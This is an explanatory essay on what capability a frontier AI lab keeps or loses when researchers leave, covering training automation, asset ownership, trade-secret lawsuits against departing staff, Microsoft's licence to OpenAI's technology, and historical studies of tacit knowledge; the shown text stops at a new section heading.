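# How much of a frontier AI lab's capability leaves when its staff defect

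## What does a frontier AI lab's capability consist of?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Part of its capability lies in its property (the finished models, the code and the data-centre contracts). The rest lies in its staff, who know how to make the next model and have opinions about what it should be. The distinction rarely matters until many of them leave to start or join a rival, or threaten to do so in order to pressure their own board.

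Suppose most of a lab's researchers and engineers resign on a Friday. On Monday, the remaining company (the legal entity, its assets and whoever stayed) can still do nearly everything its customers pay for. Its models answer questions as they did last week, subscriptions renew, and a small staff can probably keep the service running. But a year later, the company may be unable to offer a better model than it had that Friday, while its competitors have improved theirs. How likely that is depends on which steps in making a model need people and which ones machines can run alone.

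### How a model comes about

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without help from the people who trained it. Labs rarely describe in full the work that leads to the finished weights, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents nearly all of it for six models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. The largest isn't quite a frontier model, but as far as outsiders know, the big labs go through much the same stages.

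In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. This stage uses most of the computing, and a mistake can waste much of it, so the team ran small experiments beforehand to settle the main choices, which were how fast the model should learn and how much web text, code and mathematics to train it on. A shorter middle stage, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of better text, taught the model to handle long documents.

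Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work. The team trained five versions, including one for search and one for using tools. Each version attempted tasks, an automatic checker scored the results, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five into one model, which takes a few minutes. They tested the merged model and trained it further on demonstrations of tasks it still did badly. Testing goes on throughout. The last step is serving, which means running the finished model on data-centre chips for users.

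Automated systems handle most of the supervision of a long training run. The K2-Horizon project restarted runs automatically after hardware faults and treated these restarts as routine. A monitoring program also checked the training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, every half hour and rewound the run to an earlier saved copy if the loss jumped. The largest model's pretraining was rewound 40 times, counting all causes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another project, records only two cases, 2.0% of the logged failures, in which automatic recovery failed and someone had to repair the system manually.

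Other teams had a rougher time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 AI chips, followed 12 chains of automatic retries, and eight of them failed in the end, mostly on software or network faults that no restart could cure. One chain failed 30 times in a row. On another occasion retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the chip licences after a hardware replacement. The share of failures that a plain restart will fix seems to vary a lot between systems: *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73% for a smaller system of 256 chips. (Many of the remaining failures need a hardware reset or replacement, which need not take an expert.)

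The automation also encodes people's expertise. The K2 Team's monitor compares the loss with fixed thresholds, which a person must retune if the normal range shifts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a pretraining run with a single loss spike, and attributes this stability to diagnostics that its team had built for the purpose. The K2 Team also decided to change the mix of training data after about 7 trillion tokens, which no monitor would have done. A handful of people could perhaps finish a run that others had designed, but designing the next one is a different job.

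### The parts, and who holds them

The K2 Team's release shows roughly how compact a lab's technical assets are. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. The training data for the model family come to 21.6 terabytes. The published code fills 17 repositories and makes up most of a training stack, which is the code, data pipelines and tools a lab uses to train and test its models. Such assets are easy to copy, but they belong to the company, and trade secret law is an obstacle to departing staff who want to take copies.

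Compute, the computing capacity that a lab uses to train, test and serve models, consists mostly of AI chips in data centres. The company signs the contracts for it, and still holds them and owes the payments when staff leave. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Staff who leave need compute well before their first big training run, to find out which of their ideas work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, points out that a lab with less compute finds it harder to run experiments. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

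The brand and users also stay with the lab, at least at first, because customers have built its models into their products and habits, and few of them know who trained what. Money already in the bank stays too, which for Anthropic is $131 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate, but new money may follow the people who leave. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes newer labs, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, that attract attention for their talent rather than the size of their computing clusters. Sequoia, as an investor, has its own interest in such stories, but a lab's ability to raise money depends on what investors believe.

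Written methods are the lab's internal documents, experiment records and recipes. The most valuable are algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute. Staff who defect leave the documents behind but remember the gist of what they wrote.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, says that published reports show what worked but leave out the loss spikes, the late-night debugging and the quiet bugs that spoil a run. Hugging Face's own team restarted a run after a trillion tokens. People learn to train models by doing it, so a team that trains one every quarter improves much faster than a team that trains one a year. Confidentiality agreements do little to contain this knowledge.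 *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they can limit the disclosure of specific information but don't stop general expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs.

Research direction is the judgment about which ideas to try next and which to drop. No lab can test everything, and Hugging Face warns that a perfect experiment on an irrelevant choice wastes as much compute as a sloppy one on an important choice. The last component is the ability to recruit. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that in one week Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design of today's language models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Researchers of that rank attract others, so hiring one or two can bring in more, and losing one can lead others to leave.

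| Asset | Default holder after a departure | Does it lose value with time? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Remaining company | Yes, within months, as better models appear |
| Training data | Remaining company | Slowly |
| Training stack | Remaining company | Yes, unless people maintain it for new chips and model designs |
| Compute | Remaining company, with the bills | Over years, as chips age and contracts end |
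| Brand and users | Remaining company | Slowly, then faster once the product falls behind |
| Access to capital | Cash with the company; new money may follow the leavers | Cash lasts until someone spends it; investors' confidence can go quickly |
| Written methods | Documents with the company; the gist with both | Yes, as others publish or rediscover them |
| Tacit knowledge | Leavers, and any colleagues who stay and share it | Yes, without practice |
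| Research direction | Whoever set it, often among the leavers | Yes, without fresh experiments |
| Power to recruit | Mostly the leavers | Depends on how they do next |

Most of the last column is judgment. For the weights there are measurements.

### Today's models and next year's

A lab's present capability is what its models and products can do today. Its rate of improvement is how fast it makes its next models better. A walkout barely reduces present capability, since the company keeps the model weights, but it may greatly slow the rate of improvement.

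One way to guess how long a company could rely on its present capability is to estimate how soon anyone could download an equal model for free. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. That may understate the lag, because the gap was about 8 points, the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, where makers can't have trained on the questions. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months. A British government institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are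 catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

If those lags hold, a model that was the world's best when the staff walked out would have a free equivalent between four and ten months later, and competitors' paid models would overtake it sooner. The company would keep its brand, its compute and customers used to its product, so revenue wouldn't vanish when the free equivalent appeared, but it would be charging for something close to a commodity.

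The distinction also explains how a lab can look both healthy and worrying. Google DeepMind still had all its models after Shazeer and Jumper left, but *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported doubts about whether it could stay at the forefront. The departures can't fully explain those doubts, because its models had already lost the top places on the leaderboards and its releases were coming more slowly than its rivals'.

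It is hard to say how many people the rate of improvement depends on. Hugging Face thinks two or three people, with enough compute, could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. A few people can therefore take a lot of capability with them if they leave, or keep a lot going if they stay, but Llama 3 is far behind today's frontier. The models may also take over some of the work, and any skill in their weights stays with the lab when staff leave. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models already write much of its code and do more and more of its research, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

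### What the company loses and what the leavers gain

When staff leave a lab, what their new employer gains can differ from what the lab loses. Only one party can hold a given chip or dollar, so one side's gain is the other's loss, but many people can hold the same knowledge. If an engineer leaves and three colleagues know the same tricks, the new employer gains a good deal and the old one loses very little. When someone's skill lies in getting results out of one particular training stack, the old lab loses a lot, and the skill is much less useful at a company with different code.

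Some knowledge disappears when a team's members leave for different employers, because the team may know things together that no member knows alone. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, warns that if a company vanished tomorrow, much of its unwritten knowledge would be lost permanently. AI labs seem at least as exposed, because so much of their practice is recent.

Economists have mostly studied the firms that hire departing staff. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises earlier evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have it. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traced AI workers across 16,000 US firms, using more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. It found that the benefit to the hiring firm depended on how the previous employer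 was organised, so the gain doesn't depend only on the person hired. Productivity gains at the new firm are also a poor measure of the damage at the old one.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes every frontier organisation as absorbing new talent while it loses operational understanding, yet the frontier has kept advancing despite this constant turnover. A mass exit is worse than the same number of resignations spread over three years, because when people leave gradually there is always someone left to teach the newcomers.

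The company and the leavers therefore need separate estimates. The company's estimate should cover how far its rate of improvement falls and for how long. The leavers begin with no weights, no training stack and usually no compute, so their estimate should cover rebuild time, which is the number of months they need, from a stated start date, to match the best models of the day.

### Why a board should care

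A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, and the weights, code and contracts belong to the company it controls. Employees can threaten to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in a letter in November 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The strength of that threat depends on how much of the lab's capability would actually leave with them. A board might wait it out if the lab can manage with its present models for a while, but probably can't if it must have a competitive model next year. A board acting out of concern for safety also has to consider what the leavers would do next, since slowing its own lab achieves little if they soon resume the work elsewhere. Staff are still putting pressure on labs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Maria Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt that is reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has also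 given its employees a small formal role. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), an independent trust elects most of the board, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and employees receive a class of shares that can vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would give staff some power over the board without anyone having to resign.

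## Which assets do law and contract keep with the company?

A departing engineer could carry a lab's weights and code out of the building on a few hard drives. Law and locked accounts prevent this, but they protect some assets much better than others. Departing staff can't take a contract for chips with them, but it is nearly impossible to stop them from taking a training trick they remember.

### Property, passwords and bills

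Code is the simplest case. Under US copyright law, an employer owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, and labs usually also have employees sign contracts that assign their inventions to the company and require confidentiality.

It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because US copyright protects human authorship and weights are computed by a training run. Labs therefore rely mostly on secrecy. They limit who can copy the full files, log who opens them and close a leaver's accounts at once. Much of the raw text in the training data belongs to other people. The lab has the licences it bought and its own filtering and labelling work, which it can also keep secret.

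Compute stays with the company because the supplier owes the capacity to the customer that signed the contract. A departing team can't claim a share, since such contracts typically bar a transfer without the supplier's consent. The company can't easily get out either, because many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, sells most of its capacity this way, and by September 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy about $22.4 billion of it. A month later OpenAI committed to another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. After a walkout, the remaining company could use its chips to serve existing models, or perhaps sublet them.

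Trademark law keeps the brand with the company, so a new lab can't call its product ChatGPT or Claude. User accounts, chat histories and business contracts also stay with it. But customers are free to leave, and many could switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon.

### What counts as a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, provided its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. California's statute sets nearly the same test. To win a case, the owner must also show misappropriation, which means that someone acquired the secret by improper means such as theft, or disclosed or used it without permission while knowing, or having reason to know, that it had been acquired improperly or under a duty to keep it secret. It is legal to work out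 the same information independently or by taking apart a product bought on the open market.

Employees may also take their general knowledge, skill and experience to the next job, even if they gained all of it at the old employer's expense. Weights and source code clearly belong to the company, but it is often unclear whether a training method does.

Suppose a lab spends months finding that its models learn better if it lowers the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step) earlier than other labs do. The finding fits on one line of a configuration file and cuts the cost of every later run by, say, a tenth. It can qualify as a trade secret while competitors don't know it. But an engineer who leaves can remember it without copying a file, then suggest it in a meeting at the next lab, where it will sound like any other hunch from an experienced person. Memorising a trade secret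 doesn't make it lawful to use, but the old employer would struggle to show where the hunch came from.

The owner must also describe the secret precisely enough for a court to tell it apart from common practice. "Lower the learning rate early" is so broad that it looks like ordinary engineering. The exact numbers are easier to protect, but a rival can pick slightly different ones and get most of the benefit. Protection also ends once the method becomes generally known, and in AI someone else may well publish it within months. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, warns of a tendency to claim too much as trade secrets, since plenty of information a lab keeps confidential would not qualify.

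California, where most of the big US labs are based, voids nearly all noncompete clauses. Partly for that reason, its courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let a judge stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions a judge puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows.

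### Waymo and the downloaded files

The lawsuit most people in the industry have in mind is *Waymo v. Uber*. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, resigned the next month and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought in 2016. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, sued in February 2017. Its evidence included the download records and a supplier's misdirected email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's.

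In May 2017 Judge William Alsup barred Levandowski from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensor at issue, and ordered Uber to return the files. But Alsup also thought Waymo had overreached, because some of its more than 100 claimed secrets were general engineering approaches, which any trained employee may carry from job to job. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information, so no jury decided whether Uber had used any. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, then a presidential pardon. If he had taken no files and left with only what he remembered, Waymo would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

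### xAI against an engineer, and against OpenAI

Two suits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bear more directly on what a frontier lab can keep. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, unlawful computer access and fraud. It alleged that he had uploaded the company's code to a personal account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that the allegation concerned the "entire code base", and that Li's lawyer worried that complying with a court order could incriminate his client in a possible criminal case.

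Judge Rita Lin granted a restraining order within days. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for a forensic examination of up to 14 days and to list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion of its material. The order was to lapse on 7 October 2025 unless extended. The ban on working would end once the files were gone, although Li would still know just as much about training xAI's Grok models.

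OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. He denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him was still open in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI in quick succession. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code, and several had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. Lin dismissed that version in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a passage quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI told them to steal anything or that they used stolen material after they arrived.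 The restraining order had made this worse for xAI, as Beck Reed Riden point out. Because it kept Li out of OpenAI, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had put his knowledge to use.

The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, from June 2026, lists the alleged contents of his slides: xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best, the causes of its post-training problems, and how it trained the model's behaviour. This list nearly summarises the know-how a lab would least like to lose. An xAI engineer confirmed that the slides disclosed several secrets, and the first page was labelled "confidential material".

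Lin still dismissed the case, this time for good. Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and she saw no sign that OpenAI had asked for anything secret. xAI hadn't filed the slides with its complaint, so their level of detail was unclear, and it hadn't alleged that Li displayed them. OpenAI's interviewers could have taken the label to refer to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment quiet. Lin also held that even if the interviewers had recognised a secret, merely hearing it would not have counted as acquiring it, because a company has to do something to acquire a secret.

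The ruling addresses only what xAI was able to allege before the two sides exchanged evidence. Lin didn't find that the methods on the slides were free for anyone to use. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI filed an appeal with the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. OpenAI has asked for more than $1 million in legal costs. For now, though, a California lab that hires a rival's researchers and asks them in general terms what they worked on seems fairly safe from a suit by the rival.

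### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, also in northern California. The case concerns consumer devices, so it offers little evidence about model training, but it shows how much a former employer can get with better evidence. The defendants include Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who spent 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who moved in January 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, Apple alleges that Tan told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions when they interviewed at OpenAI, and that Liu kept an Apple laptop and used it to download confidential documents after leaving. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple also accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to draw information out of applicants. These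 are allegations about OpenAI's own conduct, the kind Lin found missing from xAI's complaint.

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but Apple has accused far fewer. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported that in August Apple named at least 11 more people who it believed had kept or used its information. OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Apple wants to discourage its staff from leaving. The San Francisco Examiner's *OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter battle* (2026) reported that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thinks at least some of the alleged conduct is legal.

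At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, though he called Apple's request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that an employee who came from Apple and later went back sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence for this.

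OpenAI then agreed with Apple not to use the disputed information and to have specialists copy the devices of 14 employees, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October, which made Apple's request for an injunction moot. The agreement gives Apple's expert access to the copies and leaves the main claims open, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). By late October no court had ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret. Apple gained a good deal from three months of litigation, but the agreement does not require any of the 400 people to return.

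### How would anyone prove it?

Even with good evidence of copying, a lab would have trouble showing that a rival used a secret to train a model. The use of a stolen customer list shows when the thief starts calling the customers, but outsiders can rarely tell which method produced which ability in a trained model, and often its makers can't either. Beck Reed Riden see the best precedent in a 2019 case over self-driving cars, *WeRide v. Kun Huang*. The start-up WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its code for a new company, AllRide. WeRide had no access to AllRide's code, so its expert argued that AllRide, which had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of the men left, could not have built that ability from scratch so quickly. The judge accepted this, along with a tell-tale position of the radar on the roof, as grounds for a preliminary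 injunction.

A very fast rebuild could therefore become evidence against people who leave an AI lab to found their own. Speed is weaker evidence in AI than in self-driving cars, because every lab improves quickly and many good methods are public. Still, a spinout lab is probably more exposed than an established company that hires a few people. OpenAI could plausibly say that it didn't know what Li was bound to keep secret, but founders can't say that about their own obligations to a former employer.

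### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Employees who leave a lab lose access to its weights and code, but they can lawfully work with them again if they join a company that already has a licence to use them. Microsoft has had such a licence since its early investments in OpenAI, which is why it was a credible destination for OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

Under the terms then in force, which ran to 2030, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and technology in its own products, but only those made before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when that had happened. In principle, the board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to later models by declaring AGI.

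OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Microsoft's rights to models and products now run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. An independent panel has to verify any declaration of AGI. The licence excludes OpenAI's consumer hardware. Under the agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, meaning the confidential techniques used to develop its models, lasted until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models did not count as research methods, so the earlier date didn't apply to them. Microsoft can also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but the agreement limits its training compute if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel has verified AGI.

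In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The published summary doesn't mention the research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2030 date still stands.

If OpenAI's researchers moved to Microsoft together, they would probably have access to the weights they had trained, much of the code and a great deal of compute, but not to OpenAI's brand or its users' accounts. OpenAI would keep its own copies of everything, but Microsoft could build on the same models with the people who made them. If the same group went to Google or founded a start-up, it would get neither the weights nor the code unless OpenAI agreed to license them. The 2026 amendment makes such a licence easier to grant, but the company,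 and ultimately its board, would still have to grant it. Researchers who built open-weight models can download them like anyone else, wherever they go.

Licences this broad are rare between a lab and an outside company, although some buyers now negotiate one as part of the deal to hire a lab's staff. Microsoft's licence covers only what OpenAI makes. If most of the researchers had left, OpenAI might not have made much that was new, and this limit would have mattered more each month.

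## What do researchers carry in their heads, and does it work elsewhere?

Staff who join a company with no licence to their old lab's code have to work from memory. How far memory can take them is an old question in the study of science. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how they stay upright, and written instructions wouldn't be much use to a child who was learning. Polanyi thought a scientist's skill was partly of this sort. (Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, quotes the line in a proposal for AI assistants that share know-how between colleagues, but expects them to capture only "residues" of it.)

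Sociologists later tested the idea on cases where one group tried to build something that another group had already built.

### Copying a laser

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. It was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

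Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. One Canadian told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Those who succeeded had all learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. Collins counted 12 links through which the knowledge had passed, four of which involved someone moving for a long period.

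A circuit diagram, for instance, doesn't show where the parts should sit. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone who had visited a working laser would build a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which would make the connecting wire too long for the laser to work.

The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. One group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Experienced people can also pass on unnecessary requirements. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. A second British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both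 lasers worked.

### Copying a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen if a country stopped designing nuclear weapons and its designers died without training successors. They concluded that to make the weapons again, the country would partly have to reinvent them, regardless of what was in its archives.

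Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed current and retired staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American nuclear weapons design laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest computers in the world, but still relied on their own judgment about which results to trust. One of them had tried to put all he knew into a classified textbook and failed. According to the book version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a newcomer with a background in physics took "five years to become useful". In the late 1980s the country had about fifty good designers.

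MacKenzie admits that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, so the designers had a motive to sound irreplaceable. The history of other countries' bombs is better evidence.

The Soviet Union had documents from the American atomic bomb project but none of its scientists. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They needed four years, slightly more than the original had taken, and had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments.

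Britain's bomb project more closely resembles the case of an AI lab's defectors. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, in most of its divisions, and had left their papers behind under an agreement with the Americans. Back in Britain, they helped write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't attack. The whole atomic research establishment was first planned to have fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on weapons. The bomb took five years, and its final design differed from the one they had meant to copy.

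Missing know-how explains only some of the delay. Britain and the Soviet Union also had to produce their own plutonium. The Soviet Union had to do this after a devastating war, and in Britain other parts of the state were slow to release skilled staff. An AI team that leaves without compute may similarly have to wait for chips, however much it knows.

Livermore began in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents but very few people who had designed a weapon. Its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, its first hydrogen bomb gave less than a tenth of the expected yield in 1954, and it had no success until March 1955. A company whose researchers have left might be in a similar position, with the documents but few experienced people, although Livermore made its task harder by choosing new designs over proven ones.

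However, there is evidence that people can design a bomb without weapons experience. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists in the 1960s who knew nothing about weapons, to find out whether they could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. They could, though they never had to build it. The first tests by other countries also all seem to have worked, although lack of experience added years of effort.

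Outsiders may also misjudge where the effort will go. Mackenzie and Spinardi mention in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

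### The price of an algorithmic secret

AI researchers know some things they could tell a new colleague in a sentence and others that would take years to teach. Most algorithmic secrets are easy to pass on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for the government's help against Chinese espionage, which gave him a reason to make the secrets sound valuable, and he offered no example. But the arithmetic makes his figure easy to believe.

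Suppose a lab has a method that cuts the compute needed to train any model by two-thirds. If a model costs its rivals $1 billion to train, the lab can train an equally good one for $333 million and save $667 million. More likely, it will spend the full $1 billion and get a better model, which a rival without the method could match only by spending $3 billion. The method would then be worth up to $2 billion to that rival, provided it had $3 billion and was willing to spend it on the model.

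A secret worth $100 million only has to cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by a tenth, and one better setting could plausibly do that.

Compute savings can also be expressed as a lead in months. Amodei estimated that better methods cut the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold each year. If a lab needs 1/*a* as much compute as its rivals, and they improve at that average rate, they will take 12 × ln *a* / ln 4 months to match its present efficiency.

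| The lab's efficiency advantage | Saving on a model that costs rivals $1 billion | Months for rivals to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $667 million | 9.5 |
| 2 times | $500 million | 6 |
| 1.5 times | $333 million | 3.5 |
| 1.11 times | $100 million | 0.9 |
| None | $0 | 0 |

By this measure, a $100 million secret is worth less than a month. Even the threefold saving may not keep a lab ahead for nine months, because rivals can also buy more compute. Amodei put the growth in spending at something like tenfold a year. A rival that improved on both counts would get forty times as much out of its training each year, and would close a threefold gap in under four months. (Spending can't grow tenfold a year for long when single runs already cost this much, so that is probably too fast.)

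The advantage also shrinks when rivals find the method or a partial substitute for it. If a different trick halves their costs, the lab's threefold advantage falls to 1.5, and its saving on a model that now costs them $1 billion falls to $333 million. Once rivals have the full method, the lab loses the advantage, though it still trains more cheaply than it used to.

Leavers also can't use the secret until they have the compute for a large run, and it may get out while they wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the method has a one in twelve chance of getting out each month. After a year, there would be a 35% chance that it was still secret, and the expected advantage on a $1 billion run would have dropped from $667 million to about $235 million. After two years, the advantage would be a little over $80 million. These figures ignore whether the leavers may lawfully use the method. The company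 they left still has the method in its code, so it loses only exclusivity, and at first only against the leavers' new employer.

A single method that cuts training compute by a factor of three would also be exceptional. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested well-known innovations on small models and found that together they saved less than a factor of ten. Earlier research had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They traced most of that gain to a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If the benefit of today's secrets also grows with model size, some of them are worth a lot to a lab with a billion-dollar cluster but very little to a start-up still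 training small models.

### Knowing what failed

For each method a lab uses in a training run, it has usually tried several others that didn't help. A researcher who remembers them can save a new employer the cost of trying them again. Suppose a team tests twenty ideas at $5 million each and keeps two. A rival starting from the same twenty would have to spend up to $100 million to find out which two work, unless a former member of the team told it.

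The real sums are probably larger, because training the final model is a small part of what research costs. Amodei said the Chinese lab DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars training the model that made it famous, and billions on the research and other work around it, as Anthropic had on its own. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

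When researchers leave, the company keeps the records of its failed experiments but may lose the knowledge of why they failed. A log may show that a run went badly without showing whether the idea was bad, the code had a bug or someone lost interest. People who were there may know, but newcomers would have to guess or run the experiment again.

Knowledge of failures can also mislead. An idea that did nothing for a small model in 2023 might work well on a large one in 2026, but someone who watched it fail is less likely to try it again. A departing team takes these prejudices with it, much as the laser builders passed on their belief in precise electrodes.

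### Keeping a large run alive

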